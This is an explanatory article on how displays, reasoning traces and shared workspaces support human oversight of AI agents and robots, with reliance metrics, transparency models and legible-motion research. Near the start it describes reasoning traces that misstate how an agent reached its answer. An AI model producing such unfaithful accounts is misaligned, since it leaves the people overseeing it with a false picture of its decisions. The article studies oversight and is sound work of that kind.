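# Shared workspaces and visual displays of AI reasoning

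## How a display connects an AI system to a person's decision

A display of AI reasoning is anything that shows a person an AI system's state, reasons or intentions, such as a paragraph of text, a diagram, a log of actions or an image that a robot projects onto the floor. A shared workspace is a lasting document or record that a person and an AI system can both read and change. Designers build displays and workspaces partly for convenience and partly for oversight, which means a person's ability to notice that an AI system is going wrong and to correct or stop it. Whether displays help with oversight is an empirical question, and researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology, robotics and machine learning have each studied part of it.

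Many of these systems run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a text. This lets them answer questions, write code and give instructions. Current language models often work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. A product may record it in full or as a summary, and the record for one answer is called a reasoning trace. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as searching websites, filling in forms and making payments.

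Visavadia (2026) reports in *MoneySuperMarket brings insurance price comparison to ChatGPT* that in December 2026 MoneySuperMarket, a British comparison site, was bringing its insurance comparison service to "dots", OpenAI's personal AI agents. Suppose a driver asks an agent like this for the cheapest car insurance policy that includes a courtesy car. The agent collects quotes, drops a few and recommends one at £540 a year. But it mistakenly requested quotes for "social, domestic and pleasure" use, the usual British wording for cover that excludes commuting, and this driver commutes.

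An answer alone would show the insurer's name, the price and a button to buy. Nothing on that screen relates to commuting, so the driver can catch the mistake only by reading the policy documents. A reasoning trace would run to several paragraphs about excesses, courtesy cars and prices, with one sentence in the middle on the type of use. A diagram might have boxes for the driver's details, arrows from those boxes to the quotes, and a cross through every quote that the agent dropped. The mistake would be easy to see if the designer gave "use of the car" a box, but invisible otherwise. An editable plan, which is already a small shared workspace, would list the agent's steps and assumptions before the agent requests any quotes, including the type of use, which the driver could overwrite.

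### Three points of failure

Any of these screens can leave the driver with the wrong policy, and for quite different reasons.

The display may misrepresent how the system reached its answer. Suppose the trace gives price as the reason for the recommendation, but the agent actually took the first qualifying quote in the list. The trace is then unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what determined the answer. Language models sometimes produce unfaithful reasoning text, and a diagram of that text repeats its errors and can add others.

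The person may misread an accurate display. The driver sees "social, domestic and pleasure use" and assumes it covers the trip to the office.

Or the person may understand the display and still decide badly. The driver knows that the policy excludes commuting, but the old cover runs out at midnight, the screen has no button for changing the type of use, and buying now feels safer than starting again.

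*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar scheme, in which a successful explanation requires an accurate prediction from the model, a faithful explanation that meets the user's needs, and a user who properly understands and uses it. The scheme fits oversight imperfectly in two ways. It treats understanding and use as one condition, although a person can manage one without the other. It also counts a wrong prediction as a failure of the explanation, on the grounds that explaining a wrong prediction can mislead. But in oversight, the display exists to help a supervisor catch wrong output, so a faithful display of a bad recommendation succeeds if the supervisor can see from it that the recommendation is bad.

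The losses at each step compound. Suppose a display reports the decisive fact correctly nine times in ten, readers then understand it nine times in ten, and those who understand it act on it correctly nine times in ten. If the three steps are independent, readers act correctly on the fact in about 73% of cases. The steps are probably not independent, and Bove and colleagues expect some failures to amplify one another.

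### A test for each step

Checking faithfulness doesn't require users. A developer can change the fact that the trace names as decisive and see whether the recommendation changes. Bove and colleagues want faithfulness assessed before anything else, because the task is purely technical and the other checks build on it. This order seems right, because a high comprehension score on an unfaithful display only measures how well people have absorbed something false.

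Comprehension is hard to test because people read things into a display that are not there. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each participant saw three standard explanations of a single applicant's score. The first ranked the applicant's features (such as items in a credit history) by how much they pushed the score up or down, the second showed what would have to change for a different outcome, and the third plotted the score as a single feature varied. Participants generally read an explanation correctly when it contained the information the interviewer asked for, but when it did not, they often made an unfounded assumption about how the explanation worked and based their answer on that, without noticing that the explanation did not support it. Some, for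 example, treated the shape of the plotted curve as a sign of how important the feature was.

More information did not reliably correct these errors. Xuan and colleagues gave the same participants a dashboard with further explanations and a chatbot that fetched them on request, and the misunderstandings often persisted. In an online study with 316 people, a chatbot helped when it first pointed out what the current explanation could not support and then supplied one that could. Tests of a display should therefore include questions whose correct answer is "I can't tell from this". An ordinary quiz about the AI system would miss the problem, because a person can misunderstand a chart and still guess the system's behaviour correctly.

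It is also possible that nobody read the display. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that the researchers had assumed participants would read every AI explanation in detail, but found from their data that this was wrong.

The decision needs its own test because a supervisor needs more than knowledge. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four requirements from earlier work: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce a risk, self-control (not being exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. A display supplies the knowledge but may do little for the other three. In their workshops, groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer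 anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. A clearer display of the grading would have saved them some seconds, but they would still have had too little time to check every answer.

A test of decisions has to give people cases where the experimenter knows the right answer, let them accept or reject the AI output, and count how often they decide correctly. Some of that output must be wrong, because otherwise the experimenter cannot tell a careful supervisor from one who presses "accept" every time.

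### Trust and reliance, preference and comprehension

Many studies measure how people feel about a system instead of what they do. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) also make it in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, and add that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a system. The driver whose cover ends at midnight may buy the policy despite distrusting the agent, and another driver may trust the agent fully but reject its recommendation because a friend had a bad experience with that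 insurer.

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) points out that researchers can wrongly expect people to rely on a system because they report trusting it, or wrongly infer trust because people rely on it. Trust and reliance do tend to rise together, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust scale correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice at r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied more on AI systems than on human experts, even though they trusted the experts more.

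Likewise, people can prefer a display without comprehending the system. They may like the display, find it clear or enjoy using it, yet be unable to say correctly what the system did and why. In *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools*, Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist (2024) list understandability as a separate design aim from transparency (disclosing how the system works) and explainability (giving reasons for a particular output). They did so after two of the seven experts they interviewed objected that providing an explanation may not be enough.

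Feeling competent is a poor sign of having understood. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people's sense of their own competence did not correlate with how much they had learned. Enjoyment of the task correlated with slightly less learning (r = −0.09) and slightly more acceptance of wrong advice (r = 0.10), though both correlations are too small to rely on. These results give designers no reason to expect that users will learn most from the display they rate highest.

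### Counting good and bad reliance

A common definition, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites while noting that the literature has not settled on one, is that people rely appropriately when they agree with the AI where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. As a measure:

$$\text{appropriate reliance} = \frac{\text{correct output accepted} + \text{wrong output rejected}}{\text{all cases}}$$

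There are two ways to fall short, and each has its own rate. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong output accepted}}{\text{all wrong output}} \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct output rejected}}{\text{all correct output}}$$

For example, two people might use an AI system that is right in 15 of 20 cases. One accepts 13 of the 15 right answers and 4 of the 5 wrong ones. The other accepts all 20.

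| | Right answers accepted (of 15) | Wrong answers accepted (of 5) | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective user | 13 | 4 | 70% | 80% | 13% |
| User who accepts everything | 15 | 5 | 75% | 100% | 0% |

The selective user handles 14 cases correctly by accepting 13 right answers and rejecting one wrong one. The other user handles 15 correctly but catches no errors, and a script could do the same. When every decision is between two options, appropriate reliance equals the accuracy of the final decisions, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. Accuracy can therefore rise by five percentage points while oversight disappears.

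This is not a quirk of the numbers. Schoeffer and colleagues work out what happens when a person cannot tell right AI output from wrong. Let *q* be the AI's accuracy and *a* the share of its output that the person accepts, at random as far as correctness goes. The expected accuracy of the final decisions is

$$a q + (1 - a)(1 - q)$$

As long as the AI does better than chance, average accuracy rises steadily with *a* and reaches its maximum, *q*, when the person accepts everything. Someone who cannot tell good output from bad will therefore never beat the AI alone, on average. This means a display can improve accuracy just by making people more compliant, which would look like a success in an experiment that reported only accuracy.

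The formula also shows that the selective user did little better than chance. This user accepted 17 of 20 answers, or 85%. Someone who accepted 85% at random would expect to be right in 67.5% of cases, or 13.5 out of 20. The user's selectivity added only half a correct decision to that. With the same 17 acceptances, a perfectly discerning user would have accepted all 15 right answers, rejected three of the wrong ones, and been right in 90% of cases.

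*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result with real participants. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it was broken down by type of input. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. If overall scores rise while people catch no more errors than before, the gain must come from accepting more of the right advice. That gain is useful but is not better oversight, and the paper warns against treating the result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

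Comparing over-reliance rates across studies requires checking their denominators. Raees and Papangelis describe the "traditional" way of counting, which 10 of their 22 experiments used, and other measures for which people decide on their own, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. One of these measures defines over-reliance as the number of correct first decisions that people changed to incorrect ones because of the advice, divided by all cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. Suppose the selective user disagreed at first with six of the AI's right answers and two of its wrong ones, then switched to the AI's answer in four of the six and one of the two. The totals in the table would stay the same, but over-reliance by this measure would be one in eight, or 12.5%, compared with 80% in the table.

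The argument for the lower figure is that reliance "cannot be inferred" when the person's first decision already matched the advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) puts it. In three of the four wrong acceptances, the user would have been wrong without any AI. The lower figure is therefore a fair measure of how far the AI misled the person, but oversight depends on how many of the AI's errors get through, which the higher figure measures. The two-step method also requires an independent decision before the AI is involved. The driver did not choose a policy before asking the agent, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings nobody makes such a decision. They also note that people who do may anchor on their first answer.

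These measures need a known right answer, and Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have applied them mostly to classification tasks that have one. They fit less well when a driver is choosing among twenty policies, because a driver who rejects a bad recommendation still has to find a good policy. The formulas also give every error the same weight, but a driver who wrongly rejects a good policy loses perhaps an hour, while one who wrongly accepts a policy without commuting cover may have to pay for a crash.

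Some displays add a number, such as "75% confident", and the useful property of such a number is calibration: the match between confidence, in the AI or in oneself, and how often that confidence turns out to be justified. Answers that carry 75% confidence should be right three times in four. The usual score for stated confidence is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

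$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated confidence, *o* the outcome and *N* the number of cases. A score of zero is perfect. If the AI system in the example shows 100% beside all 20 answers, its score is 0.25, entirely from the five errors. If it shows 75% beside all of them, the score falls to about 0.19 and the calibration is exact, but the driver still can't tell which five answers to doubt. Showing 95% beside the right answers and 40% beside the wrong ones would lower the score to about 0.04 and let the driver see which answers to doubt.

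## What a person supervising an autonomous system needs to be shown

Someone supervising unmanned vehicles or a power plant has to follow a changing situation, often while doing something else. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this kind of supervision for decades. One of their central concerns is that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, describes this problem, known as the automation conundrum.

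### Situation awareness

In Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness (1995), a supervisor needs three levels of awareness: perceiving the relevant elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen in the near future.

Suppose one operator guards a base with a drone, a boat and a ground vehicle. The operator perceives that the drone is flying to the north gate with 30% of its fuel left. The operator then comprehends that the drone cannot watch the gate for long before it has to return, and projects that the gate will be unwatched in about ten minutes. An operator who overlooks the fuel gauge will not reach either conclusion.

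Experimenters usually measure situation awareness either by asking people factual questions during the task or by having them rate their own awareness. In one experiment in the review that did both, a more transparent display improved the answers to the factual questions but not the self-ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that self-ratings measure confidence in one's awareness more than awareness itself, so results that rest on them deserve less weight.

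### The agent transparency model

An operator who understands the situation may still not understand the software planning the vehicles' routes. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted Endsley's levels to this problem at the US Army Research Laboratory. They define transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Level 1 of their model covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, including the chance of failure and the uncertainty of the prediction.

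One example is IMPACT, a prototype interface for a single operator in charge of several unmanned vehicles. The operator calls a "play", a ready-made manoeuvre that the operator can modify, and the software plans how to carry it out. Suppose the operator calls a play to inspect an unknown truck at the north gate of a base, and the software proposes sending a drone although a ground vehicle is closer.

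At Level 1, the screen shows the goal of the play, each vehicle's role, its speed and its remaining fuel. The proposed route appears on a map as a dashed line, which turns solid once the operator confirms it. If the operator loses contact with the drone, a red cross marks where and when this happened, and dashed lines show where the drone was heading and where it is now programmed to go.

Level 2 has to show why the planner did not choose the ground vehicle. Chen and colleagues take up a proposal to give the largest icons to the vehicles that can arrive soonest and to fade the icons of those that suit the task poorly. The ground vehicle would appear large but faint, because it would arrive first but lacks the right camera. A grid of blocks represents the drone's fuel, and the blocks the plan would use turn red if they fall below the line at which the drone must refuel.

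At Level 3, the screen shows how long the inspection should take, how likely it is to succeed and how reliable the planner's inputs are. Wide margins around the projected path show that the drone may stray from it, and a colour code marks a weather report too old to rely on.

Uncertainty belongs on the display because it can change the right decision. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, had people search simulated buildings as fast as possible, with a robot scout advising them on armour. A search in heavy armour took about 7 seconds. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if there were gunmen inside. If *p* is the chance of gunmen, the expected time in light armour is

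$$3 + 20p$$

seconds, so heavy armour is faster whenever *p* exceeds 0.2. A scout that is 70% sure a building is empty should therefore recommend heavy armour, and a bare report of "no gunmen" would make that advice look like a mistake. The least transparent robot in the experiment gave only such a report and a recommendation. A more transparent version added a bar showing how much danger the robot perceived.

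The best way to display uncertainty is less clear. Chen and colleagues found the literature inconclusive, but they lean towards ranges and graphics over bare probabilities, partly because people misjudge extreme values. For example, an increase from 95% to 99% looks slight, but writing it as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, makes the roughly fivefold improvement easier to see.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues do not think an operator always needs all three kinds of information about an agent. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. The experiments do little to settle this, because in all 17 that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, researchers compared displays that added information cumulatively. If the fullest display does best, the benefit could come from the predictions alone or from the predictions and reasons together.

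The model is meant to help operators trust the agent as much as its reliability warrants. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a clear view of an unreliable agent should lower it. They also count separately the cases where an operator rightly overrides a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one.

### Teammates and task limits

Even with all of this on the screen, the operator may have no way to act on it. According to another line of research, a machine needs observability, predictability and directability to work as a teammate. Observability means that people can see the machine's state and how it is changing. Predictability means they can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means they can redirect it, for instance by changing an assumption behind its plan.

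Observability and predictability overlap heavily with the transparency model, but directability calls for a control as well as a display. The insurance driver with no button for changing the type of use lacked such a control. At the base, directability would let the operator tell the planner that the ground north of the gate is flooded and get a new route. The argument seems sound, but when van de Merwe and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2021, they found no experiments on the model built on these three requirements that met their criteria.

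Ecological interface design starts from the task instead of the machine. Obolonkova (2025), in *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms*, traces it to methods that engineers developed for complex settings such as nuclear power, naval operations and milk pasteurisation. The designer first analyses the work on five levels of abstraction, which link its overall goals to the physical objects involved. The display then shows the relationships and limits found in this analysis.

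For the drone, an ecological display might draw the area it can reach and return from on its remaining fuel. The drone can't complete a route that leaves this area. Suppose the planner selects the drone for such a route because it wrongly calculates the range from a full tank. A display of the planner's reasoning would show "drone selected: sufficient range", which accurately reports a mistaken conclusion. An ecological display that reads the fuel gauge directly would show the route leaving the reachable area, so the operator could check the plan without relying on the planner's account of it. But this check fails if the gauge is wrong, and the operator can't tell from the reachable area alone what the planner will do next.

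In practice designers mix the two. For Level 2, Chen and colleagues recommend sized and faded icons and fuel blocks, which come from a proposal for ecological displays. They also cite several studies in which ecological displays helped operators understand agents and predict their behaviour. Ecological displays probably suit fuel and terrain best, because a designer can work out the limits in advance. Those limits are harder to work out for a language-model agent with an open-ended task.

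### How the early results have held up

The founding experiments gave operators different amounts of this information and compared how well they performed. Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the transparency model with simulated vehicles. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) object in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* that such simulations represent robots as moving points and leave out important physical properties of real ones.

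Van de Merwe and colleagues describe two similar experiments in which operators defended a base with land, air and sea vehicles. An agent proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and the operator had to choose the best one. In other experiments, people looked out for threats while watching a video feed of a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers. In one of these, the screen showed the robot's resources, then its priorities, then the expected effect on its resources and the uncertainty of the forecast.

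The model's developers were pleased with the results. Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that operators' performance consistently improved across their studies as the agents became more transparent, and that people found transparent agents more trustworthy. The wider review, in which eight of the 17 experiments used their model, is less uniform. Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the results by what the operator had to do:

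| Operator's task | Experiments | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to an agent's proposals | 6 | Measured once, with a result that depended on the test | No change | Three found better decisions about which proposals to accept; effects on speed varied |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Better or unchanged | Lower in most | Better in most |
| Monitor only | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Hardly measured |

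The results for proposals matter most for oversight because operators became better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones. Greater compliance alone would not produce both improvements. No experiment in the review found that transparency made decisions less accurate. However, 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other people without experience in the job, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 participants.

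Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and found too little evidence to conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, and an average over very different tasks and displays may hide a benefit in some of them. But the result counts against the claim that transparency consistently improves performance.

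More recently, Tatasciore et al. (2024) again found benefits from greater transparency. People used the automation more accurately, made correct decisions faster and perceived their workload as lower. Showing the automation's confidence had no net effect on these outcomes, although people relied on the automation less when its confidence was low.

Trust also rose in the experiment by Tatasciore et al., as it had in the studies that Chen, Barnes and colleagues summarise. By the transparency model's own standard, this is an improvement only if the automation deserved more trust. Decision accuracy is better evidence, and on the whole it suggests that transparency helps people who must accept or reject specific proposals. The evidence that it helps people who only watch is much weaker.

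### Displays for robot swarms

Icons with a size, a shade and a fuel grid work for three vehicles but not for hundreds. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) studied operators in charge of four swarms of 200 simulated drones each. The swarms worked like bee colonies looking for a new hive. Drones explored an urban area of about two square kilometres, returned to a hub to report the targets they had found, and collectively settled on one. The hub then moved there and the search began again, so each swarm made two decisions in sequence. The operator had to help each swarm pick the most valuable target in range and keep two swarms from moving to the same one.

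One display showed every drone, while the other showed each swarm as a single abstract object. Operators performed better with the abstract display, and those with different abilities performed about equally well on it. In this task, an individual drone's position made little difference to the choice of target.

Roundtree and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which abstract displays did worse than displays of individual robots when operators had to send a swarm to one place while avoiding another. A plausible explanation is that this task requires operators to know where the swarm's edges are. Other studies found that abstract displays did as well or better when the capacity of the communication link varied.

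Predictions helped in another cited experiment, in which a communication delay made a swarm of robots hard to control. Operators who saw a display of where each robot would be in 20 seconds performed as well as operators who had no delay. The forecast was useful because a command suited to the robots' current positions would arrive too late. Robots can also convey such forecasts through their own movements, without a screen.

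Operators who share a system also have to keep track of each other. Patel and colleagues put 18 students in pairs and gave each pair nine real robots and eight minutes to move six objects to a goal area. Participants used a tablet that overlaid information on its camera image. Each pair did the task under four conditions: no feedback from the robots, labels on the robots, panels and a log at the edges of the screen, and the labels, panels and log together.

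Participants understood their teammate's intentions best when the screen showed everything. They also reported the least effort in that condition and the most with no feedback. However, they trusted the system most when they had only the panels and the log. The study is small and these results are self-reported, but they suggest that extra information doesn't always add to the user's effort.

### Why more information can hurt

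Extra information can raise or lower a supervisor's workload. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* (2021) gives the example of a robot that explains an abnormal condition on the road, so people don't have to guess. But an overlong explanation or a complicated animation takes effort to process. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026), people perform best at moderate workload. Too little leads to boredom and lapses of attention, while too much leads to errors and can compromise situation awareness.

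The simplest drawback of transparency is that it gives the supervisor more to read. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, workload rose with transparency mainly because participants reported more physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the additional text. In another, people's eyes rested longer on the display as symbols for the agent's motives, predictions and uncertainty were added.

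Some additions take time to read but give the reader no new information. One robot in the review announced what it saw and did, with messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". A fuller version added that the purpose was to avoid a collision, but this did not improve situation awareness. That is unsurprising, since most people would have guessed the purpose.

Compressing the information can also make it hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues discuss an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trustworthiness. Users would have to remember many combinations, and two versions of the icon could look almost identical but mean different things.

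Information can also draw attention away from the task. The best evidence comes from Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear control room operators, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe. In two of the experiments, the researchers showed the automation's activity beside the relevant plant components and added dedicated displays and spoken feedback. Operators reported less workload, responded faster to upsets and detected more deviations.

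In a third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant, and two separate displays showed its past and current activities. Situation awareness and workload did not change, but operators detected fewer deviations and checked system information less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew operators' attention and that operators had trouble monitoring the agent and the plant at once. But both the agent and the display differed from those in the earlier experiments, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the declines.

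Another danger is complacency, where a supervisor stops monitoring properly because the automation usually works. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examines how the level of information affects complacency. Showing the system's reasons could in principle reduce complacency by giving the supervisor something specific to check, but fluent reasons may also make checking seem unnecessary.

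### Measuring understanding against workload

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) tried to quantify this trade-off in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They looked at explanations of a reward function, which scores how desirable each situation is for an agent. In their simplest example, every square of a five-by-five grid has a reward between −1 and 1, and the agent collects rewards on its way to a goal. The explanation is a map that gives each group of squares a single colour. A map with few colours is easy to take in but hides differences between squares.

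The information bottleneck is a method for choosing the groups. It looks for the grouping that maximises

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

Here *X* is the full description of the situation (which square), *Y* is the reward and *Z* is the simplified description (which colour). Informativeness, *I*(*Y*;*Z*), is the number of bits of information the colour carries about the reward. Complexity, *I*(*X*;*Z*), is the number of bits the colour carries about the square. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The parameter β sets how heavily complexity is penalized, so a higher β produces fewer and broader groups.

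For example, a map might show four equally likely squares with rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. Its complexity is two bits if it uses four colours, one bit if it uses two colours for two squares each, and zero if it uses one colour. A sensible two-colour map would pair 1 with 0.8 and −0.8 with −1, while a poor one would pair 1 with −1 and 0.8 with −0.8. Both carry one bit about the reward, because informativeness doesn't depend on how far apart the rewards in a group are.

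Sanneman and colleagues therefore use distortion in place of informativeness. This is the average squared error of the best guess at the reward, *ŷ*, that a person could make from the colour:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{y}(z_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

With the sensible pairing, the best guesses are 0.9 and −0.9 and the distortion is 0.01. With the silly pairing, the best guess is 0 for both colours and the distortion is 0.82, the same as with a single colour. The second colour here makes the map more complex without helping anyone guess the reward, much like the robot's remark about avoiding a collision.

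To test whether these quantities correspond to anything in people, the researchers produced maps with between one and eight regions. Some grouped the squares by reward and others by something less relevant, such as the column, so that maps of equal complexity could differ in distortion. Fifty-one people took part in the grid study. Another 47 took part in a version where the rewards depended on how much blue there was in a colour. Each person saw two maps, ranked features of the reward function by importance, drew the best route they could find and filled in a standard workload questionnaire. The results were the following rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

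| Reward function | Distortion and correct ranking | Distortion and quality of route | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smoothly varying rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smoothly varying rewards | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, stepped rewards | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

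Lower distortion was associated with better understanding of the features in every case. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, and was significant in both studies only when the researchers pooled the two reward functions and accounted for differences between individuals.

The route test failed in the colour study, where people had to read the map in one place and apply it in another. In the grid study, the map lay on the same grid where people drew their routes. Sanneman and colleagues think the extra step in the colour study may have contributed to the failure, along with some people finding the best route by luck. Complexity in bits does not account for where information sits on the screen, and that placement is also a suspected factor in the nuclear control room.

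A designer could use the method by setting a limit on workload, finding the complexity that corresponds to it and minimising distortion at that level. The designer would need to know the true reward function, as the researchers did, and their exact method slows down considerably on larger problems.

Because distortion is an average, a grouping can score well and still hide from the supervisor a rare case in which the agent goes badly wrong. Suppose one square in a thousand has a reward of −1 and the rest have 1. Using a single colour for all of them gives a distortion of only about 0.004, but doesn't show the supervisor which square has the reward of −1.

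The right amount of information also changes as a task gets busier or quieter. Akash and colleagues built a system that adjusts, from moment to moment, how much a decision aid shows. It estimates trust from whether people follow the advice, and workload from how long they take to respond. The researchers report that these adjustments can optimise the joint performance of person and machine.

But their model assumes that, of the two states, only trust affects whether people follow advice. If a supervisor rejects a recommendation after spotting an error in it, the system could therefore estimate their trust as too low and might change the display to correct a judgement that was right.

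## How robots show what they are about to do

An operator at a screen can often take a moment to study a forecast, but someone clearing a table beside a robot arm, or standing at a kerb as a driverless car approaches, has a second or two and may have no screen. They need to understand the forecast of what comes next (Level 3 in the transparency model) at a glance. Designers can convey it through the robot's movement, overlay it on the room, display it on the outside of the machine or have the robot say it.

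### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly and confidently infer it from the motion.

Suppose a robot reaches for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together. If its hand goes straight to the cup, the motion is predictable, but for much of the reach the hand could be heading for either cup. Swinging the hand out to the right first makes the target clear much sooner, but people wouldn't expect a robot to fetch a cup that way. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this difference to handwriting. People write neatly for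 others but scribble in their diaries, where a friend would not expect to find neat writing.

Their model assumes that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. Let *V<sub>G</sub>*(*Q*) be the lowest cost of getting from position *Q* to goal *G*. After the hand has moved from its start *S* to *Q*, the observer's probability for *G* is

$$P(G \mid S \to Q) = \frac{P(G)\, e^{V_G(S) - V_G(Q)}}{\sum_{G'} P(G')\, e^{V_{G'}(S) - V_{G'}(Q)}}$$

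where *P*(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. A goal gains probability when the hand makes more progress towards it than towards the alternatives. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal, *G*\*, over the whole path ξ, with more weight on the early part:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid S \to \xi(t))\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

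To put numbers on this, place the cups 40 cm in front of the hand, one 10 cm to the left of the centre line and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot wants the right-hand cup. Let the cost of a path be its length in units of 5 cm, and let the observer start out undecided. Halfway through a straight reach, the hand is 4.12 units from the right-hand cup and 5.00 from the left-hand one. The cups were equally far away at the start, so

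$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{-4.12}}{e^{-4.12} + e^{-5.00}} \approx 0.71$$

Now let the hand swing out, so that it is 10, 15 and 15 cm to the right of the centre line when it is 10, 20 and 30 cm forward. Halfway through, it is still 4.12 units from the right-hand cup but 6.40 from the other, and the probability is 0.91. The whole gain at this point comes from moving away from the wrong cup. Sampling both paths at four moments gives:

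| Time elapsed | Weight | Probability of right-hand cup, straight path | Probability of right-hand cup, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 3 | 58% | 77% |
| 50% | 2 | 71% | 91% |
| 75% | 1 | 88% | 96% |
| Weighted average | | 60% | 71% |

The curved path is about 13% longer, which is the price of the extra legibility.

Legible motion helped real observers less than the idea might suggest. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a human. Some participants had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal, and scored higher the sooner they answered correctly. They averaged 6.75 with the legible motions and 5.73 with the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The type of motion explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

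One reason is that the model has to include an accurate measure of what the observer considers efficient. For the two-armed robot, the supposedly predictable path matched people's expectations no better than the legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected this robot to reach for the object, each imagined a different motion. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought its big hand would have to go round the other object to avoid knocking it over.

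Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. With Dragan and Srinivasa's cost function, the optimiser can always raise the legibility score by swinging wider, so they capped the path's cost. In a second experiment with 297 usable responses, legibility rose as they loosened the cap and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, the widest swing left observers less confident than a moderate one did, and more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object. Legibility can also conflict with other aims. In a simulated scene, the optimiser moved the path closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because this made the goal clearer.

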